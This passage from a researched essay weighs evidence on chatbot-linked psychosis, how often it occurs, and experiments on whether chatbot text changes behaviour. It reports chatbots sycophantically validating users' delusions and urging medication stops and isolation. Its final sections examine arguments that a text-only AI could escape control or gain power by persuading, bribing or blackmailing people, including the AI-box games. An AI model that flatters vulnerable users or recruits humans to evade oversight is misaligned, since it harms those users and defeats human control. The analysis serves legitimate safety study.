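In another group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, usually to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying the words hadn't felt like their own and they should have trusted their intuition. This is good evidence that some people do what a chatbot suggests and wish they hadn't, but the acts were far less drastic than those in the lawsuits. Most of the users who had acted on conspiracy theories showed no regret and kept believing them.

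Sharma and colleagues think their figures for real disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to the conversation to say so. That is true, but at rates this low, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would inflate the figures. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT would count once, while someone who started a new chat every morning could count seven times in the week studied.

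The screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, since the researchers didn't think a chatbot should empower such users. It would probably have excluded someone who told Claude he was an assassin, as Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how often chatbots encourage violence.

To look for a trend, the researchers rated at least 500,000 more conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Both also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the increase may reflect a change in which users choose to rate conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in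 Claude.

In the same ratings, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This may explain why many cases never come to light, since people who are pleased with a conversation are unlikely to report it to a support group, a lawyer or a journalist.

### A survey of friends and relatives

Researchers can get around this problem by asking the people who know them. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He didn't tell them the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would be no more likely to take part. He asked whether they or any of their relatives, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 people who replied, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total.

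To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. The survey would then cover 623,400 people, with one case for every 8,000 or so. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

Alexander tested the method by asking readers how many of the same people were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers came within about a tenth of a percentage point of the known rates, which suggests that the assumption of 150 contacts per reader is reasonable. But people may well hide a strange belief from co-workers, which they wouldn't do with their name. If readers would have noticed a delusion in only 50 of those 150 people, the rate would be about one in 2,700. Alexander accepted that his method would miss cases that friends didn't know about.

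Careless or joking answers could instead have made the estimate too high. If one reader in 100 had ticked "yes" for no good reason, those answers would make up more than half of the positive ones. The written descriptions make this less likely, since 66 were clear enough for Alexander to classify. He dismissed six as not really psychotic, mostly because they described things such as treating an AI as a romantic partner. In 19 of the other 60, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had some other major risk factor, such as drug use. Another 16 people had picked up odd ideas but otherwise seemed mostly normal.

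That left six people who were now clearly psychotic and had no earlier problems that the reader had mentioned. From these cases, Alexander estimated the strict rate at one in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, the true rate could be less than half or more than double that estimate through chance alone, and readers may not have known about a friend's earlier breakdown. He offered his figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

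Even so, they help explain how the cases could be real without showing up in health statistics. One in 100,000 is less than 4% of the usual rate of new psychotic disorders, too little to stand out from normal yearly variation in a single region. Across 1.2 billion people, the same rate would mean 12,000 cases a year. The survey can't show that these people would otherwise have stayed well, since some people with no known risk factors become psychotic every year.

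### Registers of cases

The Human Line Project, the support group that Allan Brooks helped to build, keeps the best-known register of such cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded the group in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. The Logic reported that when he first asked for similar stories, he received ten replies in a week, six of which involved claims of a hospital stay or a death. Those proportions reflect who writes to such a project and are almost no guide to chatbot users in general.

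The support group had around 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Mills Rodrigo reported that it had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because members can include worried relatives, and one member may submit several stories or none. The growth may reflect more cases, more press coverage of the group, or both.

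A register is more useful for comparing cases. Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis had begun with someone looking for therapy. If that is right, safeguards limited to therapy-like conversations would start too late for most of these users. But the stories are self-selected, and people who were already in treatment may be more likely to tell a therapist than a support group.

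Cases are even harder to count from databases of news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), covers dozens of cases that medical professionals reported, including a murder, so counting entries would miss most of the people involved. Adding up cases from several registers would count some people twice, since the same person can appear in a lawsuit, a news story and a collection of chat logs.

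### A study that could find excess risk

To find out whether chatbots add to the number of suicides or psychotic episodes, researchers would have to start with users rather than known cases. They could draw a random sample of accounts and, with the users' consent, link it to hospital records and death certificates. Hospital records alone aren't enough because they show chatbot use only when a clinician has written it down, which also limited the Danish search.

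Simply comparing heavy users with light users would mislead, because illness can lead to heavy use. Comparing each person's weeks of heavy use with their own lighter weeks would rule out factors that stay the same, such as family history, but illness could still be causing the heavy use.

The best solution is to study chatbot updates, since software companies often release an update to a random selection of users first. If a chatbot company had released a more agreeable model this way and recorded who received it, researchers could compare later hospital admissions and deaths in the two groups. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the model, and the study would expose nobody to new risk because the release would already have happened. The comparison would show only whether one version was more dangerous than another. To test whether using a chatbot is more dangerous than using none,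 researchers could take people who rarely use chatbots, offer free subscriptions to a random selection of them, and follow both groups.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate from 9 per 100,000, researchers running such a study would have to follow about half a million people for a year, split evenly between the two groups. To detect a 10% increase, they would need around 37 million. An increase of that size would mean more than 10,000 extra deaths a year among 1.2 billion users. Independent researchers could detect it if a company with hundreds of millions of accounts let them link those accounts to health records, but a hospital could never recruit enough patients.

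## Experiments on whether chatbot text changes what people do

No ethics committee would let researchers use a chatbot to try to talk volunteers into a break-in or into giving up their medicine. Researchers can test smaller acts, such as signing a petition, giving away part of a payment or making up after a quarrel. In a randomised experiment, they randomly assign people to different chatbots, so illness, loneliness and earlier plans should be spread about evenly across the groups. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the experiment shows that the conversations caused the difference, which logs, lawsuits and case reports cannot do.

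Many of these experiments rely on what people say they did or would do. A donation that the researchers pay out themselves is better evidence than a participant's report of having followed advice, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that chatbot text changes observed behaviour. The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The 2,888 participants each had a text conversation with Claude, with a canvasser or, in the control group, with an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants could each give any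 part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves. The typical conversation lasted ten minutes. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. People seem to have given because the argument was fresh, not because they had become more generous.

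*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address. People the chatbot tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average, and the researchers measured signing straight afterwards.

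The petition experiments also suggest that studies measuring only beliefs are a poor guide to what people will do. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were no better than the others at collecting signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

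The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who already did. So in cases such as Jaswant Singh Chail's, where the person had the idea first, the chatbot may still have made a difference, because text can help people act on an aim they already hold. The comparison is loose. Someone who likes a petition can usually sign it with one click, but Chail had to do much more to act on his idea.

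Most participants also seem to have been bad at noticing when a chatbot was wrong. In the canvasser study's larger experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues checked each persuader's claims. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). These were healthy enough people discussing public policy for a quarter of an hour, which makes it less surprising that Allan Brooks believed ChatGPT when it told him it had tested his theory.

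### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

In the court cases, nobody has shown that a company instructed its chatbot to bring about a particular act. An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that situation, because ChatGPT was instructed only to give advice and stay on the subject. The experiment involved 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as human advisers. The others decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with one of the advisers and some with nobody.

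On average, people who had talked to ChatGPT pledged £25.8, those with a human adviser pledged £28.3, and those with no adviser pledged £30.4. Differences this size could easily arise by chance. Yet participants had rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

The advice itself probably explains this. When Maier and colleagues put the choice directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. It affirmed the user's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. A chatbot that goes along with what users are inclined to do should change most users' decisions very little.

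The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the published figures, talking to ChatGPT could have lowered the average pledge by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. An effect as large as Claude's in the canvasser trial would have raised it by about £20, well outside that range. The instruction to persuade is one likely reason for the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and charities, and a guaranteed pound is easier to give away than a small chance of £97.

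If the instruction does matter, a chatbot directed to influence people is much more effective than one that is merely agreeable, at least at getting donations. Most of the messages in the public cases look more like agreement. But donations may be a poor test of agreement's effects, because few people start with a strong wish to give that only needs encouragement.

### Following personal advice

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how often people act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed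 a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

These are self-reports, so some people may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. GPT-4o also gave the control group suggestions, about hobbies, so the 16-point gap shows that people more often reported following advice about serious matters than about leisure. It doesn't show how many would have done the same things without advice. Someone told to see a doctor about a bad knee may already have planned to. Researchers could separate the effect of advice from existing plans by having the chatbot suggest one of two reasonable steps at random and checking which of them people took.

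Luettgau and colleagues randomised whether GPT-4o had personal details about the participant, as many commercial chatbots now do. The share of participants who reported following its advice was 73.6% without the details and 77.7% with them. This is a small increase, but the model had only information from a questionnaire, and a chatbot with months of stored conversations would have far more.

People also seemed no more careful when the stakes were higher. An automated judge rated how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was, and people reported following even high-stakes advice, such as to change jobs or end a relationship, more than 60% of the time. The researchers didn't control who received such advice, so GPT-4o may have advised people to leave their jobs when they were already close to leaving.

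People don't follow every kind of advice so readily. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised models, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it was badly justified. This offers some protection against a careless chatbot, but it would have helped Stein-Erik Soelberg much less, since ChatGPT gave him detailed technical reasons to suspect his mother's printer.

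The advice in the British trial was mostly sensible. A filter caught potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, and without it about 1% of participants would have received at least one. The trial shows that many people say they follow reasonable suggestions, but it gives little evidence of how they would respond if told to stop taking a medicine. The advice also did participants little good, as those who had discussed a problem felt no better at the follow-up than those who had talked about hobbies.

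### Sycophantic advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effect of a chatbot's agreement more directly. They asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers told the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the rest. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they should apologise, put things right or change something about themselves.

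Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in *Science* in 2026. In one, people who had talked to the agreeable version of a chatbot scored 0.49 points (about 10%) lower on willingness to make up, and about a point higher on how right they thought they had been. In another, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single AI reply, and the differences were two to three times as large.

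All of these ratings measured intentions right after the exchange, and nobody checked whether anyone actually apologised. The comparison chatbot told people they were wrong, which could have made them more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been. Some of the half-point difference may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or an even-handed chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This makes it less likely that agreement alone has a large effect. It doesn't refute Cheng's result, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise.

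Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which sycophancy continued for weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They did not report spending less time with other people.

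A chatbot's agreement alone seems to have made people think slightly less of their friends without making them withdraw from those friends. No experiment has tested an instruction to avoid other people, like the one ChatGPT gave Eugene Torres.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial on loneliness and dependence by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type or to speak to one of two voice versions, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The main outcomes came from questionnaires, and measurement stopped at the end of the four weeks.

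The type of chat people were assigned had small effects. After adjusting for time spent, people who spoke to the more expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people who typed. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less dependent.

The trial is better known for finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the five-minute minimum, so this is only a correlation, and lonely people may have talked for longer. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

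Participants also used ChatGPT far less than the people in the worst cases did. Allan Brooks, for example, averaged about 14 hours a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes, or about 13 hours over the whole trial.

### Conversations that corrected or helped people

Text can also weaken a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but changed very little in a control group that discussed something else. The difference remained two months later. The researchers relied on self-reported beliefs and did not observe what participants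 did afterwards.

Later experiments repeated the result and tested what caused it. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), the conversations still changed people's minds when the AI disclosed its aim, when it wrote half as much, and when it was told to inform rather than persuade. Even one tailored message was enough. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without using facts or evidence. Larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport or appeals to empathy.

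These results are probably more relevant to Brooks, whose theory could be checked against evidence, than to Soelberg. Costello and colleagues reported in a 2026 paper that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

Chatbots may be able to treat illness as well. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. The others went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, and a difference remained at eight weeks. The scores were self-reported, and people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look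 better by comparison. Staff also watched the conversations and could step in, a protection that someone using ChatGPT alone does not have.

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can prevent suicide comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, about 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Chail similarly credited his surrender to a remark by Sarai, his Replika companion. But people are often wrong about why they did not do something, and the survey had no comparison group. It also could not include anyone who had died, so it would have found grateful users even if Replika had contributed to more suicides than it prevented. Still, thirty people volunteering the same answer is hard to dismiss entirely, and bereaved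 families who blame a chatbot for a death give the same kind of testimony.

### Average and individual effects

Almost all of these results are averages, and very different changes in individuals can produce the same average. In Cheng's live experiment, willingness to make up after a quarrel was 0.49 points lower with the agreeable chatbot. Suppose that 400 people talked to it and that it caused the whole difference. Perhaps each of them became about half a point less willing, going from 5 to roughly 4.5. Most would then probably make much the same decision about whether to apologise as they would have anyway.

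But the same average drop could arise if 351 people did not change and 49 dropped four points, from 5 to 1 (49 × 4 = 196, and 196 / 400 = 0.49). Those 49 people would have gone from fairly willing to make up to set against it, and a few of them might lose a friend.

The spread of the answers gives some evidence, because the second version would leave a cluster of people at the bottom of the scale. It would not be conclusive, because the average would also be 0.49 lower if 60 people had dropped by four points and 11 had risen by four. The researchers also could not say which individuals the chatbot had changed, since nobody can observe how the same person would have answered after talking to the other chatbot.

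Asking people for their decision both before and after the conversation helps a little, because it shows individual changes that a group average can hide. Maier and colleagues did this with their lottery, and two of the people who talked to ChatGPT cut their pledges by £96 and £73. In a group of about 150, a £96 cut lowers the average by only about 65p. However, three people who talked to a human adviser also changed their pledges by more than £50, one of them upwards. People with no adviser stated their decision only once, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds just from having time to think.

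The British advice trial shows that individual changes can be misleading without a comparison. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group, well over 100 people in all, became noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up, and any of them might reasonably have blamed the chatbot. The rate was about the same among those who had discussed their hobbies, so talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem does not seem to have been the reason.

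### Why the results do not extend to violence

The finding that ten minutes of chatbot text can triple what a professional fundraiser achieves does not imply that months of it could make someone kill, however the average arose.

One possibility is that the chatbot moved everybody slightly. A slight push changes what people do only if they were already close to doing it, so the number of extra acts depends on how many people were that close. Many people are undecided about giving 20p to a children's charity, but presumably very few are undecided about killing a relative, and those few are held back by things that a donation experiment doesn't test, such as conscience, fear of prison and the presence of other people. Nobody can estimate a number of attacks from the 21p figure without knowing how many people are near that point and how strong those restraints are.

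If the average came from large effects on a few people, the argument depends on those same people being the ones a chatbot could move to violence. No study has tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it. People who are easily persuaded in one matter may not be in another. Someone who gives away a whole pound after reading about sick children may be unusually kind, and so harder than most to turn against anybody.

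Researchers could narrow the gap by raising the stakes of the act step by step. They might offer people £1, £20 and £200 to keep or give away, or check whether they turned up for a vaccination, and see how fast the conversation's effect shrinks. Hackenburg and colleagues call for higher-stakes tests of this kind. A steep decline would be mildly reassuring, although the evidence would still come from paid volunteers who knew they were in a study.

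The experiments are equally poor evidence that chatbots are safe. Many of the people in the worst cases were ill, grieving or barely sleeping, and most talked to a chatbot for weeks, so a short conversation with a typical volunteer could badly understate the effect on them. The British advice trial was also too small to detect rare harms. If Scott Alexander's survey was right that about one person in 10,000 develops AI psychosis each year, the trial's 2,302 people, followed for three weeks, would produce about 0.013 cases, or an average of one case in about 75 such trials.

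## What the cases say about a text-only system's power to act

Some writers on AI risk consider far larger acts than a donation or an apology. They ask whether an AI that could only write to people might gain power in the world by getting them to act for it. According to the any-channel argument, a sufficiently capable AI could. The argument is about twenty years older than the Windsor case, but its defenders now cite some of the recent cases to support it.

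### Four premises

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, published the argument on his website as a dialogue. One speaker wants to seal an AI in hardware that can communicate only with its programmers. The other replies that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". *AGI Ruin*, his later essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the claim to any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". In his example, an AI orders materials by email and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do the laboratory work.

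The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered keeping an AI harmless by restricting its contact with the world, but expected that it would eventually trick the people guarding it. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reported his reasoning as "Human beings are not secure systems". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking users for help".

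None of these works numbers its steps, but the argument needs at least four premises, and different kinds of case bear on each.

1. People act on what they read. Cases in which someone carried out an instruction, such as Thongbue Wongbandue's journey to an invented address, support this directly. The persuasion experiments do too, though only for small acts. Cases of validation, such as Stein-Erik Soelberg's, are weaker support because nobody can match a message to the killing.
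2. A capable system can find people who will act. The cases show that such people use chatbots. They don't show a chatbot picking anyone out.
3. The system can choose the acts. Eugene Torres stopped the medicines that ChatGPT told him to stop, which suggests that text can determine what a person does in some detail. Jaswant Singh Chail had chosen his act before he opened the app.
4. The acts can add up to lasting power. Each one has to leave the system with something it can use for the next, such as money, access to computers, protection from shutdown or a helper who stays. None of the journeys, deaths or attacks gave a chatbot any of these.

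Even if all four claims are true, they show only that an AI could gain power, not that it would try. An account of Bostrom's book on the website of IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, calls the AI's inclinations "a separate matter".

The argument is also about systems much more capable than today's chatbots. If today's chatbots can move people to act, more capable systems presumably can too, so the chatbots' successes support the argument. Their failures count against it only slightly, because nobody claimed that today's chatbots could gain power. But because the cases involve only these weaker systems, they can't establish the most contested assumption, that a much more capable AI would be much better at getting people to serve its goals.

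### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky tested the first premise on volunteers. He played an AI in a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper a small sum if the AI was still in the box at the end. He couldn't offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released didn't count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Both agreed to keep the conversation secret.

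Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out in the March and July 2002 games, which had stakes of $10 and $20. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, in which the gatekeepers offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he succeeded. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. People probably give in more easily when only $10 is at stake, but five games are too few to show that the stakes made the difference.

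On his original page Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they are hard to interpret. He insisted on secrecy so that onlookers could not read the winning argument and say that it would never have worked on them, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether he won by argument. A gatekeeper might have let him out because it seemed the more interesting ending, or because a win for the AI would make other people take the danger seriously. Letting him out carried no real danger, since he was only playing the part of an AI. Others have since played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes one gatekeeper's loss. People are more likely to write about a surprising defeat than about a game in which they refused for two hours.

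Still, the first two gatekeepers had said beforehand that they could not imagine being persuaded. The delusion cases provide very little evidence about people like them, who were on their guard and had no known illness, but the gatekeepers' persuader was a human.

The rules also helped the AI by allowing only one gatekeeper, who could not consult friends. Yudkowsky suggested that future players might try a committee. A real system's power to act would depend heavily on how many people had to agree. Yudkowsky noted that a night janitor with a phone might be enough if security were lax. However, a bank transfer or a change to a power station usually needs several people who can call each other.

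### What Yudkowsky and Soares make of the delusion cases

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the delusion cases, including those of Allan Brooks and the man who developed bromide poisoning, in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the cases mainly as evidence that developers can't reliably control how their models behave, rather than as evidence about persuasion. They point out that a chatbot can explain why it is wrong to flatter someone on the edge of psychosis and then do it anyway, even while its developers spend months trying to stop it.

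They claim much less about what text can make people do. In their view, the cases offer "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AIs might manipulate healthy people. They also deny that the chatbots had a strategy. When ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, they write, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it.

On the page about digital AIs, Yudkowsky and Soares make the larger claim that a system that meant to influence people could do far more. Their examples are mostly harmless. Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist because a language model had produced false information about it. Language models also planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. The parade is useful evidence for the first premise because nobody suggests that the crowd was ill, although a misprint in a local paper could have had the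 same result. The storytelling event bears on the third premise because the models' invitations requested a particular action and, by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, brought a group together, although people often accept invitations to free events.

The donation experiments give some support to the idea that a chatbot has more effect when it is trying to persuade, since only the chatbot that researchers had told to persuade people detectably raised donations. This is harder to infer from the court cases, because a sycophantic chatbot follows the user's lead and so seldom has to overcome resistance. Soelberg already suspected his mother, and ChatGPT agreed with him. A system with its own aim would eventually have to ask for something the user didn't already want, and agreement alone would not persuade the user to do it. In the petition experiments, too, the chatbots mostly increased signing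 among people who already supported the cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare such a system with crime bosses who run their organisations from prison. A crime boss can do this because his organisation existed before his arrest and includes people who owe him money or fear him. A new AI system would have to recruit its first helper using only text, and it isn't clear from the comparison how it would do that.

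### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that only a few of the many chatbot users were affected, and that a good number of those were already ill. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that "AI psychosis has affected very few people as far as anyone knows". It quotes Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who reported Ms A's case, as saying that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, though not confined to them. Astral Codex Ten asks whether chatbots were causing the illness or "just catching the attention of people who were crazy already".

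The text also tended to follow the user's own concerns. Soelberg was afraid of surveillance, and ChatGPT's replies were about surveillance. Cory Doctorow's essay *AI psychosis and the warped mirror* (Pluralistic, 2025) has a good image for this in its title. A mirror can't choose what someone does, so the more accurately the image describes these cases, the less they support the third premise. The mirror fits Soelberg and Chail better than Wongbandue, who had no plan to go to New York until the chatbot suggested it.

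Most of the acts failed or achieved nothing that a chatbot could use. Jonathan Gavalas waited for a truck that never came, and Brooks's warnings to government bodies had no effect. The deaths meant fewer users for the chatbots and led to lawsuits against their makers.

Other people seldom went along with the plans either. Wongbandue's wife argued with him and the family involved the police. The officer at Windsor drew a taser. The security service asked the Danish student to leave the grounds of parliament. A system trying to gain power through one user would soon need help from people like these, who had never talked to it. But other people couldn't always protect the user. Wongbandue left anyway, and Torres followed ChatGPT's advice to have as little contact with others as possible. A person can also stop taking medication without anyone else's agreement. This may partly explain why the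 damage in these cases fell mainly on users and their families.

Critics of Bostrom's book doubted the later premises long before these cases. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one of its chapters, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned whether much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Davis said Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to a person what a person is to a mouse, and asked what would follow if it were more like what an elephant is to a mouse. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that any intelligence is limited in how well it can predict a human brain.

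If people are that hard to predict, the fourth premise is doubtful. Suppose a plan needs ten people to act one after another, and each independently does what the system wants 80% of the time. The plan then succeeds only about 11% of the time. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that writers on AI risk often assert that a capable AI would cause a catastrophe without explaining the steps in much detail. The delusion cases don't supply the missing detail.

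### Replies on selection, scale and ability

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about illness with an invented man called John. He agrees that it is wrong to tell people close to psychosis that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe, but he keeps doing it. They say that nobody should give John great power, even if his friends would have broken down without him. This is a good argument against trusting John, but it doesn't help show how much influence he has, because his friends' breakdowns are no evidence of his influence if they would have happened anyway.

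They add that some of the people affected had no history of mental illness or known risk factors and were not about to become psychotic. The press reports they rely on can't establish this, because people often have no history of mental illness before a first episode.

A better reply starts from the second premise, which requires only that some people are persuadable and that the system can find them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasises that AI companies can reach almost a billion people through chat. It argues that AI is already unusually good at exploiting human weaknesses, and that the conversations would give whoever controls the system an intelligence network to rival America's National Security Agency. The claim that a system could find persuadable people has some support. Anthropic's researchers had a model sort 1.5 million conversations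 to study harm, and a similar search could look for people who might do as they were told.

Asking more people also helps with the chain of ten. If the system asks three people to do each step and needs only one of them to act, the chance of completing the chain rises from about 11% to about 92%. But it would have to approach 30 people, and on average six would refuse. Any of those six could tell an employer, a newspaper or the police.

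Even a very large number of willing people may not include anyone with the access a task requires. Suppose one user in a million would carry out a strange errand because a chatbot asked. Among a billion users, that is 1,000 people. But if only the 500 employees of a particular laboratory could do the errand, the chance that at least one of them would be willing is about one in 2,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", but people with that access are rare, and there is little reason to expect them among the users most easily led.

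Proponents also expect chatbots to become more persuasive. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon. People who persuaded others well probably had more children, the commenter argues, so evolution has already greatly improved human persuasion, but it did nothing comparable for mathematics. The commenter then has second thoughts, since language models already argue well. Claude's results against professional canvassers suggest that models have passed skilled humans in at least one narrow kind of persuasion. That is still far from Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower, which by his definition an AI has only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

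GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o in the replay tests, so newer models are not necessarily more dangerous to their users. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would reduce the problem with patches that don't fix its cause, so they would not count this result against their argument. Presumably they would have counted a worse result in its favour. How often models endorse delusions is therefore a poor test of their view.

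### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In the cases so far, the acts did not benefit the chatbot, except for the protests after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, those protests led the company to restore paying users' access to GPT-4o. Yudkowsky and Soares write that GPT-4o had only been "reflexively flattering users" and had not tried to raise an army of supporters. They ask readers to imagine "what would be possible for a smart AI that was actually trying."

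The campaign weakens the objection that chatbots influence only a few ill people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. Of these, 6,262 were about collective action, and more described users' experiences with the model. Some of the protesters were plainly grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning.

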